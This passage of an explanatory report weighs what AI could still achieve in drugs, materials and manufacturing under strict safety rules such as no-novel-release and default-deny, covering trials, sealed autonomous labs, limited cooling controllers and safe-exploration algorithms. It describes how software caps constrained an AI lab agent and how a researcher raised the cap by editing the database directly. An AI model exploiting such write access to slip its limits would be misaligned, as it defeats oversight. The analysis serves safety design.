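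Insilico then skipped a further mid-stage trial in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported, and went straight to Phase 3. It announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient. The trial is to follow about 320 people for 52 weeks each. In July the company expected to finish enrolment by November 2028, have first results by December 2029 and, if all went well, win approval by September 2030.

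Insilico's drug would then have taken nearly 11 years from target to approval, about nine of them after the first human dose. With ordinary preclinical work it would have taken almost 14 years, so AI would have made the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. Even if the preclinical work had taken no time, the drug would not arrive before 2029. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said of the years after a candidate is ready, "You're moving with the speed of traffic." Median survival after diagnosis is about two to four years, so most people who learned they had the disease when Insilico found its target have probably died.

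Rentosertib's trials took this long under existing law, with no conservative physical safety specification to slow them, even though the company was enthusiastic and the early result was good.

### Fewer failures

Even if AI didn't shorten trials, it could help by reducing the number of drugs that fail in them. Most drugs that enter trials fail, and revenue from each approved drug has to cover the cost of the failures. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company must take an average of ten into trials for each approval. If AI raised the rate to one in five, the company would need only five.

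Fewer than one in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 trials eventually win approval. *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives the share as 7.9 per cent. *Drug Discovery*, from the consultancy Alacrita, puts it at 6.7 per cent in 2024, down from about 10 per cent a decade earlier.

A 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-designed drugs passed Phase 1, far above the industry's historical average. By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-designed molecules that had completed Phase 1 had passed, but with so few drugs the true Phase 1 pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 per cent. In Phase 2 the rate was about 40 per cent, which is roughly normal.

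The research director Alex Roland describes a newer count with similar results in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026). Over the latest three years, 75 per cent of AI-enabled programmes at small and young drug companies passed Phase 1, a substantially higher share than for programmes without AI at similar companies. The two grods did about equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. Roland warns that the sample is small and that the success rate for the whole industry hasn't changed.

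The pattern makes sense because Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how long it stays in the blood, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on its target helps people with the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes from the figures that AI has become good at making molecules with suitable drug properties but has not yet reduced the risk that acting on the target won't help patients.

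Even the Phase 1 advantage may overstate AI's contribution. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes have worked on well-understood diseases with chemistry unlikely to cause trouble. A team that picks easy targets will pass more safety tests with or without AI. Roland's count doesn't remove this doubt, because most of the programmes in it used AI to design a molecule, typically against a known target.

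Santoro reports Boston Consulting Group's estimate that, with better Phase 1 results and ordinary results in Phase 3, a drug's overall odds of reaching the market would roughly double, from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives a similar estimate from the investment data firm PitchBook, a rise from about 8 to 18 per cent. The cost per drug would probably fall by less than half, because most of the money goes on later trials.

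According to Alacrita, of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1, 47 reach Phase 2, 13 reach Phase 3 and 7 are approved. Santoro puts the average cost of a trial at about $4 million for Phase 1, $13 million for Phase 2 and $20 million, often far more, for Phase 3. At those averages, the trials needed for seven approvals cost about $1.27 billion, excluding laboratory work and the cost of capital. If AI raised the Phase 1 pass rate from 47 to 75 per cent, only 63 drugs would need to enter Phase 1 to produce seven approvals, but 47 would still enter Phase 2 and 13 would enter Phase 3, so the total cost would fall by only 12 per cent. If AI instead doubled the Phase 2 pass rate, half as many drugs would need to enter each of the first two phases, and the total cost would fall by 40 per cent.

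Small improvements at every stage would also compound. Szalay, in a piece for the OECD, calculates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at each step, for example from 30 to 24 per cent, would halve the total cost of a project. Over eight steps, raising the pass rate at each one from 70 to 76 per cent nearly doubles the number of projects that reach the end.

So the largest savings depend on predicting whether a biological idea will work in patients, which AI hasn't yet shown it can do. Primack and Rychlewski quote a review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". They report that much of the trouble is that data on human cells are too sparse or too messy to train on. A sealed laboratory could help, because robots growing human cells day and night under identical conditions could produce cleaner data, and only numbers would have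 to leave the building.

Tests on cells can only partly predict whether a drug will work in people, though. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, the legal scholar Wendy Netter Epstein and the drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi imagine an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a mechanism untested in people. They argue that only a trial in people can show whether the drug helps, however high the model's predicted chance of success. If people outside the laboratory may run that trial, its results can improve the next prediction, but if the ban covers everyone, no one can learn whether the laboratory's new molecules work in people.

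### New uses for old drugs

A drug that people already take is not a new substance, so the no-novel-release rule allows it to leave the laboratory, whatever disease it is meant to treat. Developing a new use for an existing drug also skips much of the early work, since chemists know how to make the drug and doctors know most of its side effects.

The best-known success came from BenevolentAI, a London company. In February 2020 its researchers used its software to look for approved drugs that might help against Covid-19, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials followed, and the FDA approved it for certain hospitalized Covid-19 patients in May 2022, a little over two years later. That pace would be hard to repeat for other diseases, which lack a pandemic's urgency and number of patients. Still, BenevolentAI did better with this old molecule than with a new one of its own,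 BEN-2293, which IntuitionLabs notes missed its efficacy goals in 2023.

In 2025, David Fajgenbaum's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported a smaller result. An AI tool ranked existing drugs as treatments for a rare and often fatal immune disorder, a form of Castleman disease, and placed another arthritis drug, adalimumab, first. A patient who had run out of options took it and went into a long remission. One case can't show how often the treatment would work, but the doctors could try it at once because the drug was already in the pharmacy.

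The other two rules are stricter. The containment rule forbids testing the arthritis pill baricitinib on Covid patients, because they are not behind a barrier. The default-deny rule also forbids it unless somebody has listed that use. An AI system under all three rules could suggest the drug but could not run the trial. This is roughly what happened in 2020, when software suggested baricitinib and doctors tested it.

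Old drugs also run out. The world has a few thousand of them, and for many diseases none works well.

### What drug law already forbids

Existing law already accounts for some of the years a drug spends in trials, so a no-novel-release rule should not be blamed for all of them. In most countries a company needs permission before it gives anybody a new molecule. GEN's *Insilico’s AI Candidate for IPF Doses First Patient in Phase II* reported that Insilico could launch the US part of its Phase 2 trial only after the FDA had agreed. The company needed separate clearance to test an inhaled form of the same drug, as OINDPnews' *Insilico Medicine gets clearance for Phase 1 trial of rentosertib* (2026) reported. Here the law is stricter than a no-novel-release rule, because it covers each way of using a substance as well as the substance itself.

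Drug law is in effect a default-deny rule with exceptions, which officials grant on evidence from trials rather than proof. They also accept some harm. Schrödinger, a company known for its drug-design software, halted its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, according to IntuitionLabs. A no-novel-release rule would have prevented both deaths. The law allowed the trial because patients may agree to take risks for a possible benefit, and because there would be no new cancer drugs without such trials.

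The loss from the rule is therefore whatever it forbids that the law would have permitted. If the ban applied to everyone, that would be every new medicine. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, as *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025* reports. Worldwide, companies launched 79 new active substances that year and 388 over five years, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Nineteen of the 388 were vaccines and treatments for Covid-19. Few people who propose limits on AI want to give all that up, and a ban this broad would mostly block drugs developed with little help from AI.

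A ban on only AI-designed drugs would so far have kept none off the market, because as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, on which the FDA expects to decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is disputed, because its discoverers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning. But counting only approved drugs understates the harm of a ban, because it leaves out the patients now taking rentosertib in trials and everyone who might benefit later if the drug works.

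The narrowest version of the rule applies only to the AI system's own laboratory. People may still use its designs, so the rule adds very little to existing law. Human chemists have to remake the molecule from the recipe, and human staff have to run the trials, as they do today. On the timings above, a company with a sealed AI laboratory would reach the market at nearly the same time as a rival with an unconstrained one, because both would spend about ten years in trials and review. For new drugs, retained value is therefore close to 100 per cent at present, compared with zero under a ban that applied to everyone.

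The gap would widen if regulators came to rely less on trials. Epstein and Niazi point to biosimilars, which are near copies of complex biological medicines. Laboratory instruments can now compare a copy with the original so closely that an extra trial in patients may add little, and the FDA has increasingly accepted this. They want regulators to drop requirements that no longer resolve any uncertainty. If validated models could one day replace some human trials, the law would let some drugs reach patients sooner, but a fixed ban would still keep them in the laboratory. The benefit lost to the ban would grow as AI got better at predicting what happens in the body.

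### The antibiotic

The hospital group that asked the sealed laboratory for a new antibiotic would get a file, which could contain the structure of a molecule, a recipe for making it, and results from tests against resistant bacteria in dishes and in infected mice. If people outside are allowed to act on the file, they can make the drug and apply for a trial. Based on the Santoro and RAPS figures, a tenfold speed-up of the work inside the laboratory would bring the antibiotic to patients in about 11 years instead of 15 or 16.

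Antibiotics may do somewhat better than that average. A compound that kills bacteria in a dish has already passed a fair test of the idea behind it, unlike a drug based on an untested theory of Alzheimer's. Much of the remaining risk is that the molecule harms the patient or never reaches the infection, and AI has its best record on problems of that kind. The trials can also be shorter, because doctors can usually tell within weeks whether an infection has cleared, while Insilico has to follow each patient's lungs for a year.

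If the ban applies to everyone, the hospital never gets the new drug. The laboratory could search for combinations of old drugs that still work, and the hospital might have an answer within months. The odds are worse than for Covid, because resistant bacteria are by definition those that can survive the usual antibiotics. The best candidate may also narrowly fail to qualify under the rule. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a neural network to identify halicin, an abandoned diabetes compound that killed many resistant bacteria in dishes and cured infections in mice. Chemists had known the molecule for years, but no patient was taking it, so it was not "already in use" and the laboratory would have to keep it inside.

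## What could AI still do for materials research and manufacturing?

Researchers can learn more about a battery than about a drug without leaving a sealed laboratory. An antibiotic has to work in patients outside the laboratory, but robots can build a whole battery inside it and then charge and drain it a thousand times. Many predicted materials still need to be made and measured. *From prediction to realization*, which covers AI in inorganic materials research, reports that AI had identified millions of stable structures, while chemists had made only several hundred of them.

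### How an autonomous laboratory works

In an autonomous laboratory, a model proposes a compound and a recipe, robots follow the recipe, instruments measure the product, and the model uses the result to choose what to propose next. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

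The team gave the A-Lab 57 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, a model trained on about 33,000 published procedures identified a similar known material and proposed the same starting powders. A second model suggested a baking temperature. Robots weighed the powders, mixed them with ethanol, baked the mixture for four hours and ground up the product.

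They then put the powder in a diffractometer, an instrument that records the angles at which X-rays scatter off a crystal. Each crystal structure has a characteristic pattern, so software could estimate which compounds were present and how much of each. If the target made up half the powder or less, another algorithm chose a new recipe. It recorded which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they had turned into, so it could skip recipes that would fail in a known way.

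The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days and, by the current count, made 36 of its 57 target materials. People still refilled the powders and washed the sample holders.

This loop could run in a closed lab, because only data has to leave and the products can be stored inside. The A-Lab worked in open air, so the team had to drop any candidate likely to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water, which cut the list from 432 candidates to 146. The team had already excluded radioactive elements, as well as mercury and arsenic because they are toxic. Anyone with a periodic table could check such a rule. But the team did not exclude lead, and one of the 57 targets was an oxide of tantalum and lead. A default-deny rule would have blocked that target unless somebody had deliberately permitted lead.

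### Were the compounds new?

The A-Lab team reported 41 new materials from 58 targets, or 43 with some human help. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 and concluded that none was new. A common problem was disorder. The calculations assumed that each element occupies its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two metals often share the same positions at random. The disordered version may be a compound that chemists already know, and its X-ray pattern can look almost the same as the ordered version's. Leeman and colleagues thought disorder probably explained two thirds of the claimed successes.

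In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They rechecked the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of the 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive. This doesn't refute Leeman and colleagues, because the 36 can include partly disordered versions of a target. The experiment still shows that robots can often make a requested compound, but it is poor evidence that they discover new ones.

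The dispute also shows how hard a no-novel-release rule would be to apply to materials. Specialists with the X-ray data could not agree on whether a powder was new, so a guard checking it against an inventory could not settle the question. Leeman and colleagues point out that sodium chloride and potassium chloride can blend in any proportion within a single crystal. There is no natural point at which the blend becomes a different material. The rule could count every unlisted proportion as new, which would be easy to check but would forbid many blends of ordinary salts.

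The A-Lab's mistakes were mostly on the safe side, since a rule that treats a known powder as new only keeps a harmless material indoors. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the software was generally reliable about the main compound in a powder but less so about mixtures, and it could miss a small amount of something new in a mostly familiar sample.

### Moving the robots into a sealed box

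The A-Lab's successor is closer to the laboratory these rules describe. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) put the robots and furnaces in a large nitrogen-filled glovebox. They searched for solid battery electrolytes among lithium metal chlorides, many of which spoil on contact with traces of water.

In 53 days at the end of 2025, the system made and tested 352 samples, 263 of them designed by AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5. One agent looked for odd results and proposed experiments to explain them, while another looked for patterns across all the samples. For example, a compound containing manganese and scandium conducted poorly, at 0.046 millisiemens per centimetre. The first agent found signs of an incomplete reaction and tried higher furnace temperatures, and a closely related compound then reached 0.144 millisiemens per centimetre.

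That was among the best results of the campaign, but the liquid electrolytes in today's batteries conduct at about 10. Fei and colleagues counted a sample as a success if it was nearly pure and conducted at more than 0.05. The agents had one success in their first 75 samples (1.33 per cent) and four in their last 75 (5.33 per cent), so luck could account for much of the improvement.

The sealed laboratory handled fewer than seven samples a day, about a third of the A-Lab's rate. This was partly because a heating cycle took 21 hours on average, and partly because space in the box was tight. It held two furnaces for six samples each, while the A-Lab had four for eight each. A second box would recover some of the lost speed. The containment also let the team study air-sensitive materials, which the A-Lab had to leave out.

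A verifier could also prove some useful things about such a box with very little chemistry. Even if a new chloride's behaviour in the furnace is unknown, the sample can't give off more chlorine than it contains. One gram of a typical compound in this family contains enough chlorine to make about a quarter of a litre of gas at room temperature. If the box and its filters can handle that much per gram, the chlorine will stay inside whatever reaction occurs. Proving a limit on the heat released would take more work, because that limit depends on which reactions are possible.

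The glovebox kept air away from the samples and would need changes before it could protect people from hazardous ones. Gloveboxes of this kind usually run slightly above room pressure, so that a leak pushes nitrogen out instead of letting air in. A box that holds something dangerous should run below room pressure. People also had to seal samples under plastic film by hand and carry them to an X-ray machine outside the box. A containment rule would probably treat the whole room as the contained area.

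Other laboratories are larger or faster. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a team that tested 30 catalysts in two hours, and a 60,000-square-foot robotic laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University with more than 80 major instruments. These laboratories still need people. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has an AI system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot, but Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that it still needs an expert in the loop. The room can still be sealed, because the expert can work from outside over the data line.

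### The electrolyte

A new electrolyte makes money only when batteries containing it are sold. A battery maker that asked the sealed laboratory for a new electrolyte would therefore receive a file containing its composition, a recipe for making it, and measurements from test cells that robots had charged, overheated and crushed.

A file containing the recipe for a new material is very useful if people outside the laboratory may act on it. The material doesn't need a decade of human trials before it reaches customers, so AI can speed up a larger share of the work than it can for a drug. A battery maker still has to scale production from grams to tonnes, and a powder that forms cleanly in a small furnace may come out differently in an industrial kiln. Chemists would normally compare the two products side by side, but the rule makes scaling up harder by preventing the laboratory from sending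 them a sample.

If the ban applies to everyone, the battery maker can still gain knowledge and make better use of old materials. The AI could search for better mixtures of the solvents, salts and additives that batteries already contain, provided the rule doesn't count a new mixture as a new substance. It could also adjust the thickness of the electrodes or the charging schedule. General findings would be less useful, because nobody would be allowed to sell the new materials they lead to. For example, Fei and colleagues found that the best conductivity in their chlorides rose as they left out lithium, until about a quarter of it was missing, and then fell. That helps someone choose the next chloride to make.

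If the battery's steel can splits in a scrapyard, a chloride that breaks down in damp air will form other compounds, and a verifier would need to know which ones. Anyone who wanted to release the battery on the grounds that the can is a barrier would have to apply for an exception.

The same ban would limit catalysts much less than electrolytes, because a catalyst speeds up a reaction and stays in the reactor. The 30 catalysts in that two-hour test were candidates for using electricity to convert carbon dioxide into other chemicals. If one of them could make ethylene cheaply, it could spend its whole working life behind the wall while the plant shipped ethylene, which industry has used for about a century. The wall would have to enclose a chemical plant, and filters would have to keep traces of the catalyst out of the product, but customers could benefit from a new material that never reached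 them. A better furnace lining or a membrane that separates gases could also be useful without leaving the site.

### Cooling a building inside hard limits

Much of manufacturing doesn't need new substances. A factory that makes familiar products faster or with less energy releases nothing new, so the relevant rules are limits on temperature, pressure and movement. AI has run real equipment under limits like these since at least 2018.

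*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system from Google and its sister company DeepMind that controlled the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted the effects of possible settings, and the system picked those that would use the least energy within the operators' safety limits. It ignored settings whose effects it couldn't predict with confidence. A local controller then checked the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them. If the AI broke a limit, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state, and the operators could take over at any time.

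Cooling was at first 12 per cent more efficient than before the AI took control, and after nine months it was about 30 per cent more efficient. The company had deliberately kept the AI to a narrow range of conditions and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. Gamble and Gao don't say how much smaller, but say that the range would widen as the technology matured. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said that AI gets better over time, unlike rules, and was impressed that it had learned to use winter weather to make the water colder than usual.

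A later version was tested at two sites that Google didn't own, a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) compares it with the existing controller over three months at each site, with the two mostly running the plant on alternate days. The plant used 9 per cent less energy under the AI at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex.

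It had to respect 59 limits on its own settings and 24 on what happened afterwards, such as the temperature of the water. The first set was easy to guarantee, because the software never proposed a setting outside the permitted range. For the other 24 it could only make predictions. It kept a setting if

μ + α × σ ≤ u

μ is the average prediction of several neural networks, σ is how much they disagree, α is how cautious the engineers want to be, and u is the limit. Suppose the water must stay below 8 degrees. If the networks predict 7 on average and disagree by 0.7, and α is 2, the result is 7 + 2 × 0.7 = 8.4. The system discards the setting, although the water would probably have been cold enough. In the trials, the AI stayed within these limits most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did.

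Luo and colleagues also ran into a small version of the paralysis that critics predicted for safe AI when some combinations of limits left no permitted setting. The engineers had to go through the limits with the building's managers to work out which ones were necessary. The managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every unacceptable one in advance. The paralysis did little harm because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, the AI hands control back to the ordinary controller when it has no safe action. The building stays cool and only uses more electricity, whereas a laboratory asked for a new drug has no ordinary controller to fall back on.

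Cooling buildings takes about a tenth of the world's electricity. If every cooling system used 9 to 13 per cent less, world electricity consumption would fall by about 1 per cent. The real figure would be lower, since much of that cooling comes from small home units with few settings to adjust. The saving would still be very valuable, and it would come from a system that releases only heat and water vapour.

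There is less evidence on long-term use. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google has used AI cooling across its data centres worldwide and cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent. But the 2026 survey's evidence for commercial buildings comes from the same two trials, which it describes as experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

### A chemistry instrument with a spending limit

By November 2026, language models were working under similar controls in a chemistry laboratory. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent operate an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies the molecules in it by mass. The agent had to find which of 24 reaction conditions produced the most of a particular dye. A researcher first approved the measurement method, the samples the agent could use and the number of measurements. Software checked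 each request and refused any outside those limits.

It refused 12 requests in the first 52 minutes. Later the agent worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. It correctly identified potassium permanganate as the best ingredient by a wide margin. In a replay of the data with a cap on measurements, the agent reached the best sample on about the seventh attempt, compared with an average of 14.5 attempts in random order. A tight cap did little harm because the agent chose its measurements well.

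The limits were easier for people to get round. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every sample, which meant raising the cap from 20 measurements to 30. The interface didn't allow this, so the new number was entered directly in the database, bypassing the approval procedure. The request was sensible and the change caused no harm, but anyone with write access to that database record could have changed the cap without approval.

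### Brackets and the robot factory

Robots in factories are at an earlier stage. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a new model for controlling them. Abel (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* that it was not yet available to the public. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany in which humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into the right containers, with a success rate of 96 per cent. Volvo hopes to use humanoids in production at its Belgian plant by mid-2027, according to Guyot (2026) in *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes*.

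The brackets suit conservative rules because nothing about them is new and dropping one hurts nobody. The robots are less ready for the work. If the 96 per cent success rate applies to each bracket separately, a robot would complete a kit of 20 only 44 per cent of the time. The trial was a proof of concept, and its success rate is little evidence of whether the robot might hit someone.

There are fewer results in drug manufacturing. Dalrymple's programme at ARIA funded the SAILS project, in which the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. The aim is to deliver more drugs on time and at lower cost. This would be valuable and needs no new substance, but it concerns deliveries and stock rather than reactor control. ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications.

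None of these cases refutes Greenblatt's objection that nobody could prove a whole robot factory safe. The cooling system controlled one part of a building, with operators ready to step in, and the humanoids did one job on a line that people had designed. Even for the cooling system, engineers could guarantee only the limits on the AI's own settings. A car factory contains many machines as complicated as a chiller plant, and they affect one another. One controller might let the cooling water warm by a degree while another runs a reactor slightly hotter. Both changes could be within the controllers' limits and still cause an accident together.

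But he seems wrong to treat a robot factory as close to the minimum AI must do to be useful. A controller that saves a tenth of a building's cooling energy does far less, and the building's owner would still want it. Most of the gains in manufacturing may come from many modest controllers like this one, each with a short list of limits and an ordinary system that takes over when it gets stuck.

### The faster production line

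An AI system can immediately meet part of the request from the manufacturer that wanted a faster line for an existing drug. It can plan the schedule, predict which pump will fail next and adjust temperatures within the range the factory already uses. None of this should add anything new to the tablets, and the factory can enforce the limits the way Google did.

The hotter reactor and the different catalyst are riskier. In 2018 regulators in many countries recalled valsartan, a common blood-pressure drug, because some tablets contained NDMA, a probable carcinogen. Years earlier, a Chinese supplier had changed its process to get more of the drug from the same ingredients, and the new reaction made NDMA as a by-product. It was present only in parts per million, and the routine tests weren't designed to detect it. A no-novel-release rule might also have missed it, because NDMA is not a new substance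 and people already eat traces of it in cured meat. To catch it, the rule would have to cover any substance that is new to that particular product.

Robots in a sealed laboratory could run the old and new processes side by side for months and compare what comes out, down to very small amounts. The comparison would have to be careful, because in the dye experiment, Liu and colleagues found an impurity that left the instrument at the same moment as the product, and they could detect it only from the proportions of carbon isotopes.

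If everything the new process makes above the rule's threshold is already in the old tablets, the laboratory can send the plan, and the factory can use it once the drug regulator has agreed to the change. If an unfamiliar by-product appears, the laboratory can look for a purification step that removes it. If there isn't one, a strict ban that applies to everyone would leave the manufacturer with the slower reactor, even if the by-product is harmless.

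## Can a system that may try only what is proved safe still discover anything?

Under a default-deny rule, every experiment must be on a list of permitted experiments or be proved safe before a laboratory can run it, including the first step towards something new. The list can still grow, because the result of one permitted experiment may supply the proof for the next. Machine learning researchers call this problem safe exploration, and they have worked out how far such a list can grow and what conditions safe growth requires.

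### Growing the list from its edge

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known method, an algorithm called SafeOpt. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which looks for the best setting in few trials by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using the model's uncertainty to choose the next trial. Unlike ordinary versions, which try whatever looks promising, SafeOpt chooses only from the *certified-safe set*, the experiments that current knowledge guarantees to be safe.

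One test problem used data from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrical stimulation can help the leg muscles respond, but a bad choice of electrodes is often painful. The aim was to find a good electrode pattern without trying a harmful one.

SafeOpt must be given at least one safe setting to start from and a known limit on how quickly safety can change between similar settings. Without that limit, a measurement at one setting gives no information about its neighbours.

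Suppose a reactor has a single dial, and its safety margin measures how far the vessel is from bursting. A margin of zero or more is safe. The laboratory measures a margin of 1 at setting 0, and the margin can fall by at most 2 for each unit the dial turns. At a distance d from setting 0, the margin must therefore be at least 1 − 2d, which reaches zero at d = 0.5. So this one measurement is enough to certify every setting up to 0.5.

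The laboratory then runs a test at 0.5, on the edge of the certified-safe set. The margin there could have been as low as zero, but it turns out to be 0.8. A margin of 0.8 can't fall to zero in less than 0.4 units, so the certified-safe set now extends to 0.9. The laboratory tests at 0.9 and repeats the process.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses the lowest value that the margin could plausibly have. It certifies a new setting x′ if, for some setting x already in the set,

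lowest plausible margin at x − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ 0

L is the steepest possible slope, which is 2 in the example. If the reading of 0.8 could be wrong by 0.1, the set extends only to 0.85 until further readings narrow the error.

SafeOpt chooses between settings at the edge that might enlarge the safe set and settings anywhere in the set that might be the best, and tests whichever is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that always chose the safe setting with the highest possible reward. The simpler version sometimes got stuck because it skipped unrewarding settings at the edge that would have led to better ones.

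"Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes" proves that, with a probability as high as the user likes, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and, after a finite number of trials, finds one almost as good as the best it could safely reach. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, the noise is bounded, the unknown function is not too irregular overall, and L, the limit on how fast that function can change between settings, is correct.

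### A better setting behind a gap

The best setting SafeOpt can safely reach may be much worse than the best setting overall. Suppose the reactor tests continue like this.

| Setting tested | Margin found | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.45 |

If the margin keeps falling steadily and reaches zero at 1.5, each further test covers half of the remaining distance and the set never gets past 1.5. Suppose the vessel bursts at any setting between 1.5 and 2.5, but at 3.5 the margin is 1.5 and the reactor makes three times as much product. SafeOpt will never try the setting at 3.5, even though it is safer and more valuable than the starting point.

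A better algorithm can't fix this without more information. A second reactor could behave identically up to 1.5 but also burst at 3.5. Testing only the certified settings would give the same data for both reactors, so a method that tries 3.5 in the first would also try it in the second. To be safe in both, the method must not try 3.5 in either, even though it is the good setting in the first.

*BOATS* (2024), a paper on controlling thermoacoustics, the interaction of heat and sound that can shake an engine, demonstrates how SafeOpt can miss the best setting. In its example, settings from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 were safe, and the best was 14. SafeOpt started in the lower range and never left it. It could have found the best setting if someone had given it a safe starting point near 14.

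Sui and colleagues also measured how much is lost by trying only safe settings. On 100 randomly generated problems, an algorithm with no safety limit found settings that were on average better than the best that could be reached safely, but it made unsafe trials along the way. They repeated the comparison with film ratings, treating a below-average rating as unsafe. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user rated above the threshold. Within its first four suggestions, the unconstrained algorithm included *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user rated below the threshold.

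### Finding the steepest slope

The method depends on L. If the reactor's margin can fall by 4 per unit instead of 2, it could be −1 at setting 0.5, and the first step might burst the vessel. Safe measurements can't rule this out, because the margin may start to fall steeply just beyond the last one.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) describes the same difficulty for the overall measure of irregularity that SafeOpt also uses. A finite set of samples generally gives only an underestimate of this measure, and the rules of thumb people use instead invalidate the safety guarantees. The paper proposes estimating the measure from how quickly the model's error shrinks as samples accumulate.

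In practice, most users choose a caution level that seems reasonable. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that they usually allow for two or three standard deviations of error, much as Google's engineers did when they set α for the cooling system. The safety proof often no longer holds at that level, but the system may still behave cautiously. Teams have used such methods on drones and walking robots, although one team reported safety violations after choosing the wrong settings for its statistical model. Cautious behaviour without a proof isn't enough for a laboratory under a strict default-deny rule.

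### Cliffs in chemistry

Changing a reactor's settings often has gradual effects. A tenth of a degree usually makes almost no difference, although a reaction that heats itself can be stable up to some temperature and run away above it.

Molecules that are similar, in the sense of sharing almost every atom, can differ greatly in toxicity. Acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, has three hydrogen atoms on one of its two carbons. Replacing one of them with fluorine gives fluoroacetic acid, whose sodium salt is a rat poison that can kill a person with less than a gram.

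An *activity cliff* is a pair of similar molecules that differ greatly in how strongly they act on the same target. A common benchmark, described in *GraphCliff* (2025), requires at least a tenfold difference. In one pair in the paper, one molecule binds about 30 times as strongly as the other. A standard model whose training data included the weaker molecule predicted only about a fifth of the stronger one's true strength. GraphCliff's own model was almost exactly right, though this was a single pair picked for illustration.

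The standard model's mistake would be dangerous in a safety check. It predicted that the new molecule would behave like its neighbour, and the same error would make a poison look safer than it is if its neighbour were harmless. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) notes that machine-learning models are least accurate at these cliffs, where similar molecules behave very differently.

Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, tried to predict where the cliffs are. He took 25 million pairs of molecules that differ at one position, covering 50 protein targets, and divided each change in strength by the size of the piece that changed, which gives a kind of slope. His model picked a molecule's most cliff-prone position on the first attempt 53 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent by chance. Predicting which change to make there was much harder.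 The model's rankings of the possible changes had a correlation of 0.27 with the truth, against 0.20 when he trained it on shuffled data. On unfamiliar types of molecule the correlation was −0.31, so the rankings tended to be backwards.

A chemist can use this, because finding the sensitive position takes 2.1 attempts on average instead of 3.1, but it is far too weak for a safety proof. Cuccarese's slopes are averages for each position, whereas SafeOpt needs the steepest slope anywhere. His data also cover binding to only one protein at a time. A tenfold change in binding may do no harm, but a molecule can be toxic because it binds to the wrong protein, and there is no obvious reason for toxicity to change more gradually than binding.

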